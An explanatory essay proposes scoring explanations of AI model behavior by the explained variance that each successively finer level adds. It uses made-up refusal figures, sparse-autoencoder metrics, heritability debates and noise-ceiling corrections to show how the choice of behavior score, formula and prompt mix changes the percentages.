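# Explained variance, level by level, as a standard for explanations of AI model behavior

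## What the standard asks, and the statistics it rests on

Interpretability is the study of why trained AI models behave as they do. Most of the models studied are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes down the rules the network follows, so researchers have to infer them from its behavior or from the numbers inside it.

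Explanations of a model's behavior vary greatly in their level of detail. When a chatbot turns someone away, one explanation is that it refuses harmful requests. Another describes a circuit (a small group of connected parts inside the network) that responds to one kind of harm, such as requests about poisons, and makes a refusal more likely. Both can be right. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, illustrate the point with a bushfire. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of the fire, but a lightning strike and climate change are compatible, since one explains the fire at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate.

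Statistics can measure how much an explanation accomplishes by the share of variance it accounts for. To apply this standard, researchers score a behavior and order the explanations of it from coarse to fine. The coarsest should account for most of the variance in the score, and each finer one should account for part of what the coarser ones left over. Researchers then report how much variance remains unexplained.

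### Scores, variance and levels

A behavior score is a number representing what the model did on one run. For refusal, it might range from 0, where the model complies fully, to 100, where it declines. The input distribution is the collection of prompts, with their frequencies, used to compute every other figure, so changing the prompts changes the figures even if the model stays the same. The variance of the score is its average squared distance from its mean. If a model did the same thing on every prompt, the variance would be zero and there would be nothing for this kind of explanation to explain.

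Someone who knows nothing about a prompt does best, by the measure of squared error, to guess the mean score every time. The mean squared error of those guesses is the variance itself. Someone with a good explanation can guess better, and explained variance is the share of the squared error that the explanation removes:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared prediction error ÷ total variance)

Explained variance is also called R² or the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the mean.

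A level is one explanation in a series ordered from least to most detailed. For the calculations, a level sorts prompts into kinds and predicts a score for each kind. A finer level is a refinement of a coarser one if it keeps all the coarser level's distinctions and adds new ones. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) arranges explanations this way in a tree, where examples merged at one level stay together at every higher, coarser level.

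Robertson and Wilson complain that merely descriptive levels are easy to produce, because dropping a few decimal places from a measurement creates a new level from which nobody learns anything. The standard therefore requires each level to add to the variance explained by the level above. This addition, called the increment, reduces the remainder, which is the variance that no level so far accounts for.

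### The refusal example

Suppose that a chatbot receives four kinds of prompt, equally often. The request is either harmful or harmless, and the user either makes it plainly or wraps it in a story. With made-up numbers, the mean refusal scores are:

| | Plain | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful | 95 | 55 |

Within each kind of prompt, the scores have a variance of 75, because the prompts differ in wording and the model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs. The mean over all prompts is 40. The means of the four kinds lie 35, 35, 55 and 15 points from it, and the squares of those distances average 1,425. Adding the variance of 75 within each kind gives a total variance of 1,500.

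The coarse level here is "harmful or not". Harmless requests have a mean score of 5 and harmful ones a mean of 75, halfway between 95 and 55. Both means are 35 points from the overall mean, so this level explains 35², or 1,225, which is 81.7% of the total variance. Adding "fiction or not" changes nothing for harmless requests. For harmful ones, it replaces the single prediction of 75 with 95 and 55, each 20 points away, which reduces the variance among them by 20², or 400. Harmful requests make up half of the prompts, so the average gain is 200, or 13.3%. The two levels together leave 75, or 5.0%, unexplained.

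Read literally, "it refuses harmful requests" implies a score of 100, not 75, for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Those predictions miss by 45 points on harmful fiction and by 5 points everywhere else, and the explained variance falls to 60%. The same sentence can therefore score 60% or 81.7%, depending on whether someone has assigned the right numbers to it.

The blog post *X explains Z% of the variance in Y* separates the true share of variance explained, which depends only on how X and Y vary together, from the share that a particular fitted model achieves. For example, the side length of a cube of water fixes its measured volume, apart from measurement noise, so the true share is close to 100%. A cubic curve achieves that share, and the best straight line achieves less. A badly wrong line scores below zero, because it predicts worse than guessing the mean volume every time.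 Likewise, the explanation "it refuses everything", taken as a prediction of 95 for every prompt, scores about minus 200% on refusal. No predictions from X can beat the true share, so a figure that holds up on fresh prompts gives a lower bound on what the distinction itself explains.

### Why the increments add up

The sums in the example came out exactly, and they always will, by a theorem known as the law of total variance. Write Y for the behavior score and X for the kind to which a level assigns the prompt. E[Y|X] is then the mean score within a kind, and Var(Y|X) is the variance within it. The law is:

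Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

Var(E[Y|X]), the variance that the level explains, measures how far apart the means of the kinds are. E[Var(Y|X)] is the average variance left inside the kinds. The proof splits the difference between a score and the overall mean into two parts, the difference between the score and the mean of its kind and the difference between that mean and the overall mean. Squaring the sum of the two parts gives their squares plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because, within each kind, the scores' differences from their own mean cancel.

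At the level of "harmful or not", the variance between the kinds is 1,225. Inside the harmless kind the variance is 75, and inside the harmful kind it is 475, which makes an average of 275. A finer level goes to work on that 275. Let X₁ be the coarse sorting and X₂ a refinement of it. Inside each coarse kind the law applies again, this time with X₂ doing the sorting, and averaging over the coarse kinds gives:

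Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X₁]) + E[Var(E[Y|X₂] | X₁)] + E[Var(Y|X₂)]

In the example, this gives 1,500 = 1,225 + 200 + 75. A third level would split the 75 in the same way, and so on for any number of levels. Every term is a variance or an average of variances, and variances are averages of squares, so no increment can be negative. The increments and the remainder add up to the total. An increment is zero only when the new distinction makes no difference to the mean score within any coarse kind.

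Biologists already use the expansion in this way. *The circadian oscillator analysed at the single‐transcript level*, a 2021 paper on the molecular clock in cells, applies it to counts of RNA molecules. The paper conditions on sources of variation such as time and cell area, one after another. The variance that remains after all the conditioning is the intrinsic randomness of gene expression.

The guarantee fails if the finer level drops a distinction that the coarser one drew. It also applies only to the true mean of each kind. A researcher has only estimates from a finite number of prompts, and poor estimates can make a finer level predict new prompts worse than a coarser one. Even an arbitrary refinement, such as further sorting prompts by whether their first word has an even number of letters, cannot lower the true explained variance. An increase barely above zero is therefore not an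 achievement, and the requirement that each level explain part of what remains has to mean an appreciable part.

### The case for the standard

An all-or-nothing test works badly for explanations of neural networks. As Vaintrob (2025) writes in *Dmitry's Koan*, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." A completely precise explanation would have to cover all the noise that the network picked up in training. In the refusal example, one harmful story that the model agrees to write is a counterexample to "it refuses harmful requests". A strict test would reject that explanation, even though the distinction it draws accounts for 81.7% of the variance. Under the standard, the explanation still gets credit for that variance, and the counterexample is left to be explained at the next level.

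Partial credit can also be far too generous. N-gram statistics record which words tend to follow the previous two or three, and are small enough to store on a personal computer. Yet Vaintrob points out that they account for almost all of the improvement in prediction loss (the penalty for predicting text badly) between a network with random weights and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters. Nobody would say that they explain Llama. Loss is not the variance of a behavior score, but a coarse explanation may likewise account for much of that variance and miss everything of interest. This seems to be a problem with quoting a single figure more than with the standard, under which the n-grams would be only a first level and the rest would still need explaining. But the shares added by later levels may understate their importance. Vaintrob notes that a model's quality tracks something closer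 to the logarithm of its loss, so small gains near the end can matter a great deal.

The standard would also let researchers combine results from different levels. One team might study which topics trigger refusal, another how fiction weakens it, and a third the circuits involved. If they share a behavior score and an input distribution, and each level refines the one above, their increments in explained variance can be added together. *Individual yeast cells signal at different levels but each with good precision*, a 2025 paper, does something similar for cells. It combines its own measurements with those of an earlier study to trace why genetically similar cells respond differently to a signal. Differences in the cells' capacity to express genes contributed 82% of the biological variation, differences in the capacity of the signaling pathway 17%, and noise about 1%, so gene expression capacity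 is the first place to look for why the cells differ. The yeast figures add up because the sources are uncorrelated, but increments from nested levels of explanation add up without that condition.

Comparing explanations across levels guards against a habit described in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), in which researchers start from a favored object, such as a neuron or a circuit, get promising results, and then assume that the phenomenon is organized at that level. As a counterexample, the paper cites experiments on the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still read task variables from the population's activity after excluding every neuron that was individually selective. The paper recommends testing a proposed object with evidence from adjacent levels. Reporting how much explained variance each level adds would make such tests routine, because the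 figures would show when a neuron-level explanation left most of the variance to a population-level one.

The last argument for the standard is that it helps researchers decide when to stop. After two levels of the refusal example, 5% of the variance is left, and less than that can be explained if some of it is randomness between runs. A detailed account of how the network recognizes poisons could therefore raise the explained variance in refusal on these prompts by at most five percentage points, though a researcher might still want it for other reasons.

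Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, make the corresponding argument about cell biology. Biologists can now simulate a whole bacterium through its cell cycle, molecule by molecule, but Gelens and colleagues doubt that this has brought a matching gain in understanding. They recommend building hierarchies of models and asking at each step whether the simpler model reproduces the behavior and, if it does, "what does the added complexity contribute?"

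The worked case is the cell cycle in frog embryos, where the rising and falling activity of a protein complex drives the cell into and out of division. A detailed model with five variables and 13 free parameters tracks the molecules that make the transition switch-like. A reduced model with two variables and three free parameters replaces those molecules with a response curve that experimenters measured directly. Both produce much the same oscillations. Under the standard, whether more detail improves an explanation always depends on the behavior being scored. Here, the ten extra parameters would add close to zero to a score for the oscillation, but they would improve a score for the switch, since only the detailed model explains how the molecules produce it.

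Gelens and colleagues do not measure each step's contribution as a share of variance, and they would resist treating a good fit as sufficient. When they sampled 5,000 sets of internal parameters for the detailed model, a wide range of rates for making and breaking down the key protein gave the same 40-minute cycle, because changes elsewhere in the model could compensate. When a model fits under so many settings, biologists can learn little from the fit about which setting the cell has. Explained variance has the same weakness. *X explains Z% of the variance in Y* estimates, from 32 pairs of identical twins who grew up apart, that genes explain about 79% of the variance in IQ, and the calculation uses no measurements of genes. A large share of explained variance shows that a distinction matters, but only interventions on the mechanism can establish how it matters.

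The stopping rule is less safe than it looks from the refusal example. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) reports, level by level, how much of the variance each added measure explains in how much worse a set of artificial agents do outside their training conditions. A measure of how widely an agent broadcasts information internally explains about 15%. Adding a measure of integration explains 2% more, and then adding a measure of metacognition (how well an agent's confidence tracks its accuracy) explains another 19%. Anyone who had taken the 2% as a sign of diminishing returns would have stopped just before the largest gain. Stopping is justified when little variance remains unexplained, but more than 80% remained at that point.

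### Which parts are in use

As of December 2026, no interpretability group appears to have adopted the whole standard, though several use parts of it. The most common part is a single score for how well a description reproduces something in the model. An activation is the vector of numbers inside a model at one layer and one position in the text. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, observed that almost all SAE papers report how well the original model still predicts text when the rewritten activation replaces the real one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses prose instead of a dictionary. One language model describes an activation in words, another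 rebuilds the activation from those words, and training rewards the pair for a small error. Both methods describe activations, and neither score measures how much of a behavior such as refusal the description accounts for.

The increments in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* come closer in form, but they come from adding measures to a regression one at a time, and those measures are not successively finer explanations of what a language model does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating explanations as parameters of a statistical model, which researchers would estimate with stated uncertainty and test against explicit alternatives. This proposal is in the same spirit and would supply some of the discipline that the standard needs.

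Two large laboratories have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from seeking a full account of mechanisms towards present-day safety work and describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by empirical feedback. Researchers who no longer aim for a complete explanation have to decide how much a partial one should explain.

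## Choosing the behavior, the inputs and the scale

Every percentage in the refusal example came from dividing by a total variance of 1,500. A researcher can get different percentages for the same model and explanation by measuring something else, using another formula or running other prompts. Researchers make these choices before scoring any explanation, often without discussing them in their papers.

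### Activations, loss or behavior

Most published figures for explained variance in language models measure how much of the variance in activations a reconstruction captures, usually one from an SAE. A reconstruction that captures 99% of that variance does not necessarily reproduce about 99% of the model's behavior.

A reconstruction can explain most of the variance in an activation and none of the variance in the behavior. Suppose an activation consists of two unrelated numbers, one that tracks the length of the prompt and has a variance of 99, and one that tracks danger and has a variance of 1. Refusal depends on danger alone. A reconstruction that copies the length number and replaces the danger number with its mean explains 99% of the variance in the activation and none of the variance in refusal. One that copies the danger number and replaces the length number with its mean explains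 1% of the variance in the activation and all of the variance in refusal. The scores differ because squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, while the effect on refusal depends on what later layers compute from that direction.

In real models, the explained variance of the activations and the model's prediction loss don't always change together. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Qwen3 family of language models and measured both the explained variance and the change in loss when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. Letting the SAE use about 160 dictionary entries at a time instead of 80 hardly changed the explained variance, but it generally improved the loss. In the smallest model, explained variance stayed substantial at almost every layer, while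 the model's performance with the reconstruction in place dropped markedly around layers 2 to 4 and then recovered.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one site in a small Gemma model on three behaviors, including copying and subject-verb agreement. At the level of individual prompts, the unexplained share of activation variance was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of error in predicting the features' joint effect on behavior. A score based on how well the features' separate effects account for their combined effect correlated better (0.20 to 0.43). Six SAEs in one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but these results don't support using activation scores as a stand-in for behavior. A good activation score also doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. In a synthetic test in *Sanity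 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of 3,200 true features.

Prediction loss with the reconstruction in place is closer to behavior. Researchers compare the damage with the damage from wiping out the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is the loss after the activation is wiped, and it depends on the method of wiping. *ScopeSAE* (2026) sets the activation to zero, while *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces it with its mean over the dataset. In a made-up example, the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.1 with the reconstruction, 7.0 with the mean activation and 12.0 with zeros. The same reconstruction then recovers 98% of the loss against the mean and 99% against zero, because a higher baseline loss raises the score.

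The score can also exceed 100%. *ScopeSAE* reports reconstructions that made the model predict text better than its own activations did. This is good for anyone who wants a better model, but anyone explaining the existing model should count it as an error, because that model did not make those predictions. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so improvements on some words can cancel damage on others. Because refusals make up a tiny part of ordinary text, an SAE could leave the average loss almost unchanged and still change which requests the model refuses.

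An explanation of refusal has to account for the variance in refusal, but researchers still have to choose how to score it. He and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The rule is easy to apply and gives the same result whoever uses it. However, it would count a helpful reply that opens with "I'm sorry to hear that" as a refusal, so an explanation would have to account for polite phrasing as well.

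A yes-or-no score can also hide a level's effect. If a researcher in the refusal example called every score above 25 a refusal, nearly all harmful requests would count as refused, whether or not the user framed them as fiction. The fiction level, which explained 13.3% of the variance, would then explain almost none. That is a loss only if someone cares about the difference between a firm refusal and a grudging partial answer.

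### Which formula

For activations, the usual formula replaces squared differences with squared distances between vectors, and adds them up over all samples before dividing:

pooled score = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the mean)

*SharedSAE* reports this version. Versions of SAELens and SAEBench, two software packages for training and testing SAEs, have instead divided first and averaged afterwards:

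per-sample score = 1 − average of (squared error ÷ squared distance from the mean)

The order of operations can reverse the ranking of two SAEs. For example, one activation might be at a distance of 1 from the mean and another at a distance of 10. The mean has to come from a larger dataset, because two points are equally far from their own midpoint, and the formulas agree when the distances are equal. SAE A predicts the mean for the near activation and reconstructs the far one exactly. SAE B reconstructs the near one exactly and misses the far one by a distance of 5.

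| | Squared error, near | Squared error, far | Pooled score | Per-sample score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 1 | 0 | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| SAE B | 0 | 25 | 75.2% | 87.5% |

The pooled formula divides each SAE's total error by 1 + 100 = 101, so the far activation gets almost all the weight. The per-sample formula weights both activations equally, so small errors near the mean greatly affect the score. It would divide by zero for a sample exactly at the mean.

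The two formulas seem to differ less than this on real SAEs. In one comparison their scores were roughly proportional, so using either formula throughout would have ranked the SAEs in much the same order. But the ratio between the scores changed from layer to layer, so no fixed factor converts one into the other, and comparing a pooled score with a per-sample score is meaningless.

There is a better reason to pool when explanations are given at several levels. The levels' increments in explained variance add up because a cross term in the law of total variance averages to zero. If each sample has its own weight, that term may not average to zero, and a finer level can score below the coarser one it refines.

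Another variant does not penalize a constant error. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines explained variance using the variance of the errors instead of their mean square, and an error that is the same on every sample has no variance. If someone added 20 points to every prediction of the two-level refusal explanation, the explanation would still score 95.0% by this definition. By the pooled formula, its score would drop to 68.3%, which seems fairer to anyone who relied on the predictions.

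Some researchers don't subtract the mean and instead divide by the sum of the squared raw values. In the refusal example, this raises the denominator from 1,500 to 3,100 because it adds the square of the mean score, 40² = 1,600. Guessing 40 for every prompt, which explains nothing, then scores 51.6%, and "Harmful or not" rises from 81.7% to 91.1%. *SharedSAE* uses a similar uncentered error for training but sensibly reports its results with the centered formula.

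The uncentered formula has another weakness when applied to activations. Language models produce a few massive activations, with values far larger than the rest, often at the first position in the text. If 999 activations have length 1 and one has length 100, the squared lengths add up to 10,999, and the large activation contributes 10,000 of that total. A method that reproduces the large activation and returns zeros for the other 999 scores 90.9%.

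Subtracting the mean does not cure this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that in the middle layers a single direction carried between 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance, even after centering. Write w for that direction's share. The unexplained share then splits in two:

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

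SAEs reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. The error in the other directions is multiplied by 1 − w, which makes it look tiny. In the model Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance in the other directions. The figure for total variance understated the error in those directions by a factor of about 890.

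The dominant direction is part of the model, so one could argue that an SAE deserves credit for getting it right. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which removing the weights that create massive activations severely damaged a model. But they also cite evidence that these values can be mostly the same whatever the input, so reproducing them is weak evidence that an SAE captures how a model tells one request from another. Leaving out the first position in the text cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in one Llama model, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. It is safer to report the score both with and without the dominant direction.

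Behavior scores have the same problem if they combine several measurements. A score that combined refusal, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the answer's length in words would mostly measure length. Giving each behavior its own total is simpler.

### Which inputs

So far harmful requests have made up half of the prompts, but few chatbots receive such a high share. If harmful requests fall to 1% of prompts, still split evenly between plain requests and stories, and the model doesn't change, the mean refusal score for each kind of prompt and the variance of 75 within each kind stay the same.

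The harmful and harmless means are still 70 points apart, but only 1% of prompts are now harmful, so the variance between the two groups is 0.01 × 0.99 × 70², or 48.5. The difference between plain requests and stories still accounts for 400 of the variance among harmful prompts, which adds 1% of 400, or 4, to the overall variance. Adding the variance of 75 within the kinds of prompt brings the total to 127.5.

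| | Half of prompts harmful | 1% of prompts harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1,500 | 127.5 |
| "Harmful or not" | 81.7% | 38.0% |
| Adding "fiction or not" | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Unexplained | 5.0% | 58.8% |

The explanation now scores as mediocre instead of excellent, though it makes exactly the same predictions about the same model. Its mean squared error at the coarse level improved from 275 to 79, because harmless prompts now dominate and it predicts those best. The share of variance explained still fell, because the total variance shrank proportionally more than the error did.

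Other kinds of score also depend on the inputs. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tested one SAE for the small language model GPT-2, without retraining it, on three collections of text. Substituting its reconstructions changed the model's loss by 0.009 on financial filings, 0.019 on recent web pages and 0.041 on prompts designed to induce false statements. The change on the prompts was more than four times the change on the filings, so a researcher who tested the SAE only on filings would have judged it much more accurate than a researcher who tested it only on the prompts.

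Narrow inputs can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. A well-known line of interpretability work uses sentences that are identical except for the names in them. This makes a circuit easier to find, but it also removes nearly every other source of variance. If a circuit explains 90% of the remaining variance, that figure covers only how the model handles names in one sentence pattern.

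Geneticists have argued about this problem for half a century. Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait that is associated with genetic differences between members of a population. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argued that such shares describe a population but do not identify causes. If two men each lay bricks, we can count how much of the wall each one built, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to divide the wall between them. Genes and environments work together in the second way, so geneticists divide up the differences between individuals instead. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with a different one, almost without anyone noticing.

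How much variance a gene accounts for depends on the population. A gene may account for little variance because it hardly affects the trait, or because everybody carries the same version of it. Suppose one genotype does better in the cold and another in the heat, and that they do equally well on average over the whole range of temperatures. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis will show a strong genetic effect and very little interaction between genes and temperature, which is the opposite of what holds over the whole range.

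Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variance can increase the total variance, as it does in the refusal example. With the even mix of prompts, the total variance is 1,500. If all stories are banned, only the plain requests remain. They have mean scores of 5 and 95, each 45 points from their overall mean, so the total variance rises to 45² + 75, or 2,100. The 13.3% for "fiction or not" is therefore not the share of the variance that would disappear if users stopped writing fiction.

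He allowed one exception, for causes that simply add up. If a story lowers the refusal score by the same number of points whatever the request, the analysis can recover that effect from any mix of prompts, though the share of variance still depends on the mix. Refusal in the example isn't additive, since a story doesn't change the score for a harmless request but changes it by 40 points for a harmful one.

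According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin. The most useful reply here comes from Bourrat (2019). *Heritability, causal influence and locality* treats the share of a trait's variance that genes explain as a claim about interventions in a particular population. The share is how much of the variance would result if someone could set individuals' genotypes, using only the genotypes found in that population and in the same proportions. It is therefore correct that genes explain none of the variation in skin cancer risk in a population whose genotypes all carry the same risk, and also correct that they explain some of it in a population that includes a riskier genotype.

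Bourrat adds that dependence on the population is not unique to heritability, and that rejecting causal claims for this reason would mean rejecting much of psychology too. He recommends describing the population as fully as possible and checking whether the relationship holds elsewhere. This defense has limits. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* concludes that, in the standard model, heritability reflects how much the variance would change if genetic differences disappeared, but that the usual analysis gives the wrong figure when genes and environment interact. The ban on stories involves this kind of interaction.

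The reply seems right for AI models, and it is much easier to act on with them. Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, a table showing how each genotype turns out in each environment. He thought this was impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. But anyone can send a language model the same request both plainly and as a story, as often as their budget allows. The table of mean refusal scores for the four kinds of prompt is a small norm of reaction. If a researcher publishes it along with the variance within each kind and the frequency of each kind, readers can work out the shares for their own traffic.

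The right mix of prompts depends on the question. A company that wants to know what accounts for the refusals its users meet should sample its real traffic. A researcher who wants to know which distinctions the model makes between dangerous requests should oversample those requests, because a rare behavior adds so little to the total variance that a level could omit it and still score almost as well. Either mix is fine if the figure comes with a description of the prompts, but "explains 81.7% of refusal" can't be interpreted without one.

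### How much precision

Even when the population is well described, a share doesn't settle how precise an explanation has to be. As Vaintrob notes in *Dmitry's Koan*, the n-gram statistics that recover nearly all of Llama's improvement in loss still predict text worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, or even a much smaller network of the same design. The comparison with GPT-1 is more informative than the percentage, because something weaker than GPT-1 clearly does not capture what a modern model can do.

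Demanding full precision is no better, because the explanation would then have to cover every obscure detail the model has learned. A model may, for example, have a circuit for completing one quotation from a little-known piece of fan fiction that a few dozen websites have copied. Keeping only what helps the model predict unfamiliar text probably wouldn't exclude this circuit, since the quotation is likely to appear there too. Vaintrob instead proposes that researchers state the level of loss at which they claim to have interpreted the model, using weaker models as reference points. They might report, for example, that a complete feature-by-feature account of some future Claude 5 predicts text as well as Claude 2 did.

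Vaintrob suggests deliberately degrading the model to test claims about a single circuit, which do not try to reconstruct the whole model. The researcher picks a level of loss, searches at random among weights close to the trained ones for a version of the model with that loss, and repeats the experiment on it. He hopes that memorized scraps disappear first and general mechanisms last, so that a circuit that survives heavy degradation belongs to a coarse level of explanation. He admits that loss may not be the best measure of precision, and that fine-tuning (further training that shapes a model's behavior) changes loss unpredictably. This makes the method harder to apply to refusal, which developers instill largely through fine-tuning.

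OpenAI had tried something similar, using training compute as the measure. In 2024, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues ran GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstruction in place of its real activations, which raised the loss. Training a model to that worse loss would take about a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4. A small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute, because lowering the loss even slightly takes much more compute. The made-up reconstruction from earlier recovered 98% of the loss, raising it only from 2.0 to 2.1. But if the last tenfold increase in compute had lowered the model's loss by 0.1, that reconstruction would perform only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

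More recent work mostly doesn't convert loss to compute. He et al. and Lim et al. report the change in loss itself, and *ScopeSAE* and *SharedSAE* report the fraction of loss recovered. This is understandable, because the conversion requires a curve of loss against compute for the same family of models, which outsiders rarely have. The curve also shifts whenever training methods improve. Still, without a reference point, readers may think recovering 98% is more impressive than it is.

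The simplest measure of how precisely an explanation predicts a behavior score is the typical error in the score's own units, which is the square root of the mean squared error. When half the prompts are harmful, predictions from "harmful or not" are typically off by about 17 points out of 100, and adding "fiction or not" reduces the error to about 9. When 1% are harmful, the typical error is about 9 with or without "fiction or not", which is useful to know alongside an explained-variance share of 38.0%.

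As a counterpart to Vaintrob's landmarks, a researcher could run the same prompts through an older chatbot and measure how well its refusal scores predict the new one's. If the older chatbot's scores accounted for 85% of the variance, an explanation that accounted for 81.7% might be describing what chatbots do in general, and would reveal little about the new one.

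## Estimating how much variance there is to explain

When half the prompts are harmful, the two levels of the refusal explanation leave 5.0% of the variance unexplained. Before looking for a third level, a researcher needs to know how much of that 5.0% anyone could explain. Language models usually choose each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can get a firm refusal on one run and a partial answer on the next, and no fact about the prompt predicts which it will get.

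### The noise ceiling

Suppose the variance of 75 within each kind of prompt consists of 45 between prompts and 30 between runs of the same prompt. The 45 comes from stable differences that a finer explanation could account for, such as some harmful stories consistently getting higher refusal scores than others. The 30 is randomness, so the most that any explanation could account for is 1,500 − 30 = 1,470, or 98.0% of the total variance. This share is called the noise ceiling.

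Averaging over runs raises it. The mean of ten runs has a tenth of the run variance, so the total falls to 1,473 and the ceiling rises to 99.8%. For averages of R runs:

noise ceiling = variance between prompts ÷ (variance between prompts + variance between runs ÷ R)

The variance between prompts here includes the differences between kinds of prompt. The two-level explanation makes the same predictions in both cases, but it scores 95.0% on single runs and 96.7% on averages of ten runs. Papers that report explained variance should therefore include the number of runs averaged for each score.

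The ceiling also depends on the input distribution. If only 1% of prompts are harmful, the total variance is 127.5, so a run variance of 30 gives a ceiling of 76.5%. The two levels leave 58.8% of the variance unexplained with this distribution, of which 23.5 points are noise and 35.3 points could still be explained.

To estimate the run variance, researchers run each prompt at least twice, compute the variance among its runs, and average over prompts. With one run per prompt, they can't tell an unusual prompt from an unusual run.

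Setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero makes it always pick the most likely word. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that this hides the uncertainty without removing it. A model that begins a refusal 51% of the time would refuse every time, and the request would look the same as one that it always refuses. Messing also cites work in which accuracy still varied between runs at temperature zero because of the computing infrastructure, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

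The ceiling applies to explanations that use only what is fixed before the run starts. An explanation that also used the first sentence of the reply could often exceed the ceiling, but it would explain how the model finishes a refusal rather than why it began one.

### Correcting for noise

Neuroscientists face the same problem, because a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image. Even a perfect model of the neuron's average response scores poorly if the neuron is noisy. In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (2021), Pospisil and Bair simulated a neuron that responded to 362 images, four times each. The variance between images was half the variance between repeats. Averaging four repeats leaves a quarter of the repeat variance, so a perfect model should score 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. The uncorrected score averaged the same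 in the simulation.

One remedy is to subtract the noise from both the error and the total:

corrected explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error − noise) ÷ (total variance − noise)

The noise is the run variance divided by the number of runs averaged. For the two-level refusal explanation, this gives 1 − 45 ÷ 1,470, or 96.9%, for both single runs and averages of ten. In a comparison by Pospisil and Bair, this formula did about as well as their estimator, which corrects the squared correlation between predictions and responses. The formula suits the standard better because a correlation ignores errors of scale. For example, "It refuses harmful requests", read literally as scores of 0 and 100, explains 60% of the variance but has a squared correlation of 81.7% with the scores.

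Some corrections add more error than they remove. One method in the comparison divides the raw score by a measure of agreement between halves of the trials, and averaged 104% when the true share was 50%. Even a sound estimator gives a perfect model more than 100% about half the time, and capping those values at 100% would bias the average downward. A confidence interval is more informative than a single estimate, but the common method, resampling the repeats at random, gave intervals that almost always lay entirely below the true value. A better method gave an interval of 0 to 100% for one real neuron whose estimated share was 59%.

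In *An improved estimator of Variance Explained in the presence of noise*, Haefner and Cumming also correct for a model's free parameters, which let it fit some of the noise in the data used to set them. They fitted a standard curve to the responses of 109 neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. The average explained variance was 82% before the corrections and 98% after them, so most of the variance the curve had seemed to miss was noise. But an explanation can account for nearly all the variance that isn't noise and still be wrong in some detail. A statistical test rejected the curve for 22 of the neurons, including one for which it explained 94% of the variance before any correction.

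In their simulations with a fixed total of 120 measurements, testing more conditions with fewer repeats sharply lowered the uncorrected score but hardly changed the corrected one. For language models, this is a reason to run many prompts twice each rather than a few prompts many times.

### Multilevel models

Subtracting one noise estimate is enough if runs are the only source of noise. Researchers who test several models on many prompts have more sources to separate, and a multilevel model lets them estimate these together. Its "levels" are groupings in the data, such as runs within prompts, not levels of explanation.

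These models combine fixed and random effects. A fixed effect is a difference that researchers want to estimate for its own sake, such as the effect of harmfulness on refusal. For a random effect, they treat the members of a group, such as prompts, as a sample from a larger population and estimate how much that population varies, because they aren't interested in any particular member. The result is a variance component, the part of the total variance that the statistical model assigns to one source. Among harmful stories in the refusal example, the variance component is 45 for prompts and 30 for runs.

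The intraclass correlation is the share of variance between groups. It is also the expected correlation between two runs of the same prompt. Among harmful stories it is 45 ÷ 75, or 60%. Over all the prompts it is 1,470 ÷ 1,500, or 98.0%, which is the noise ceiling for single runs.

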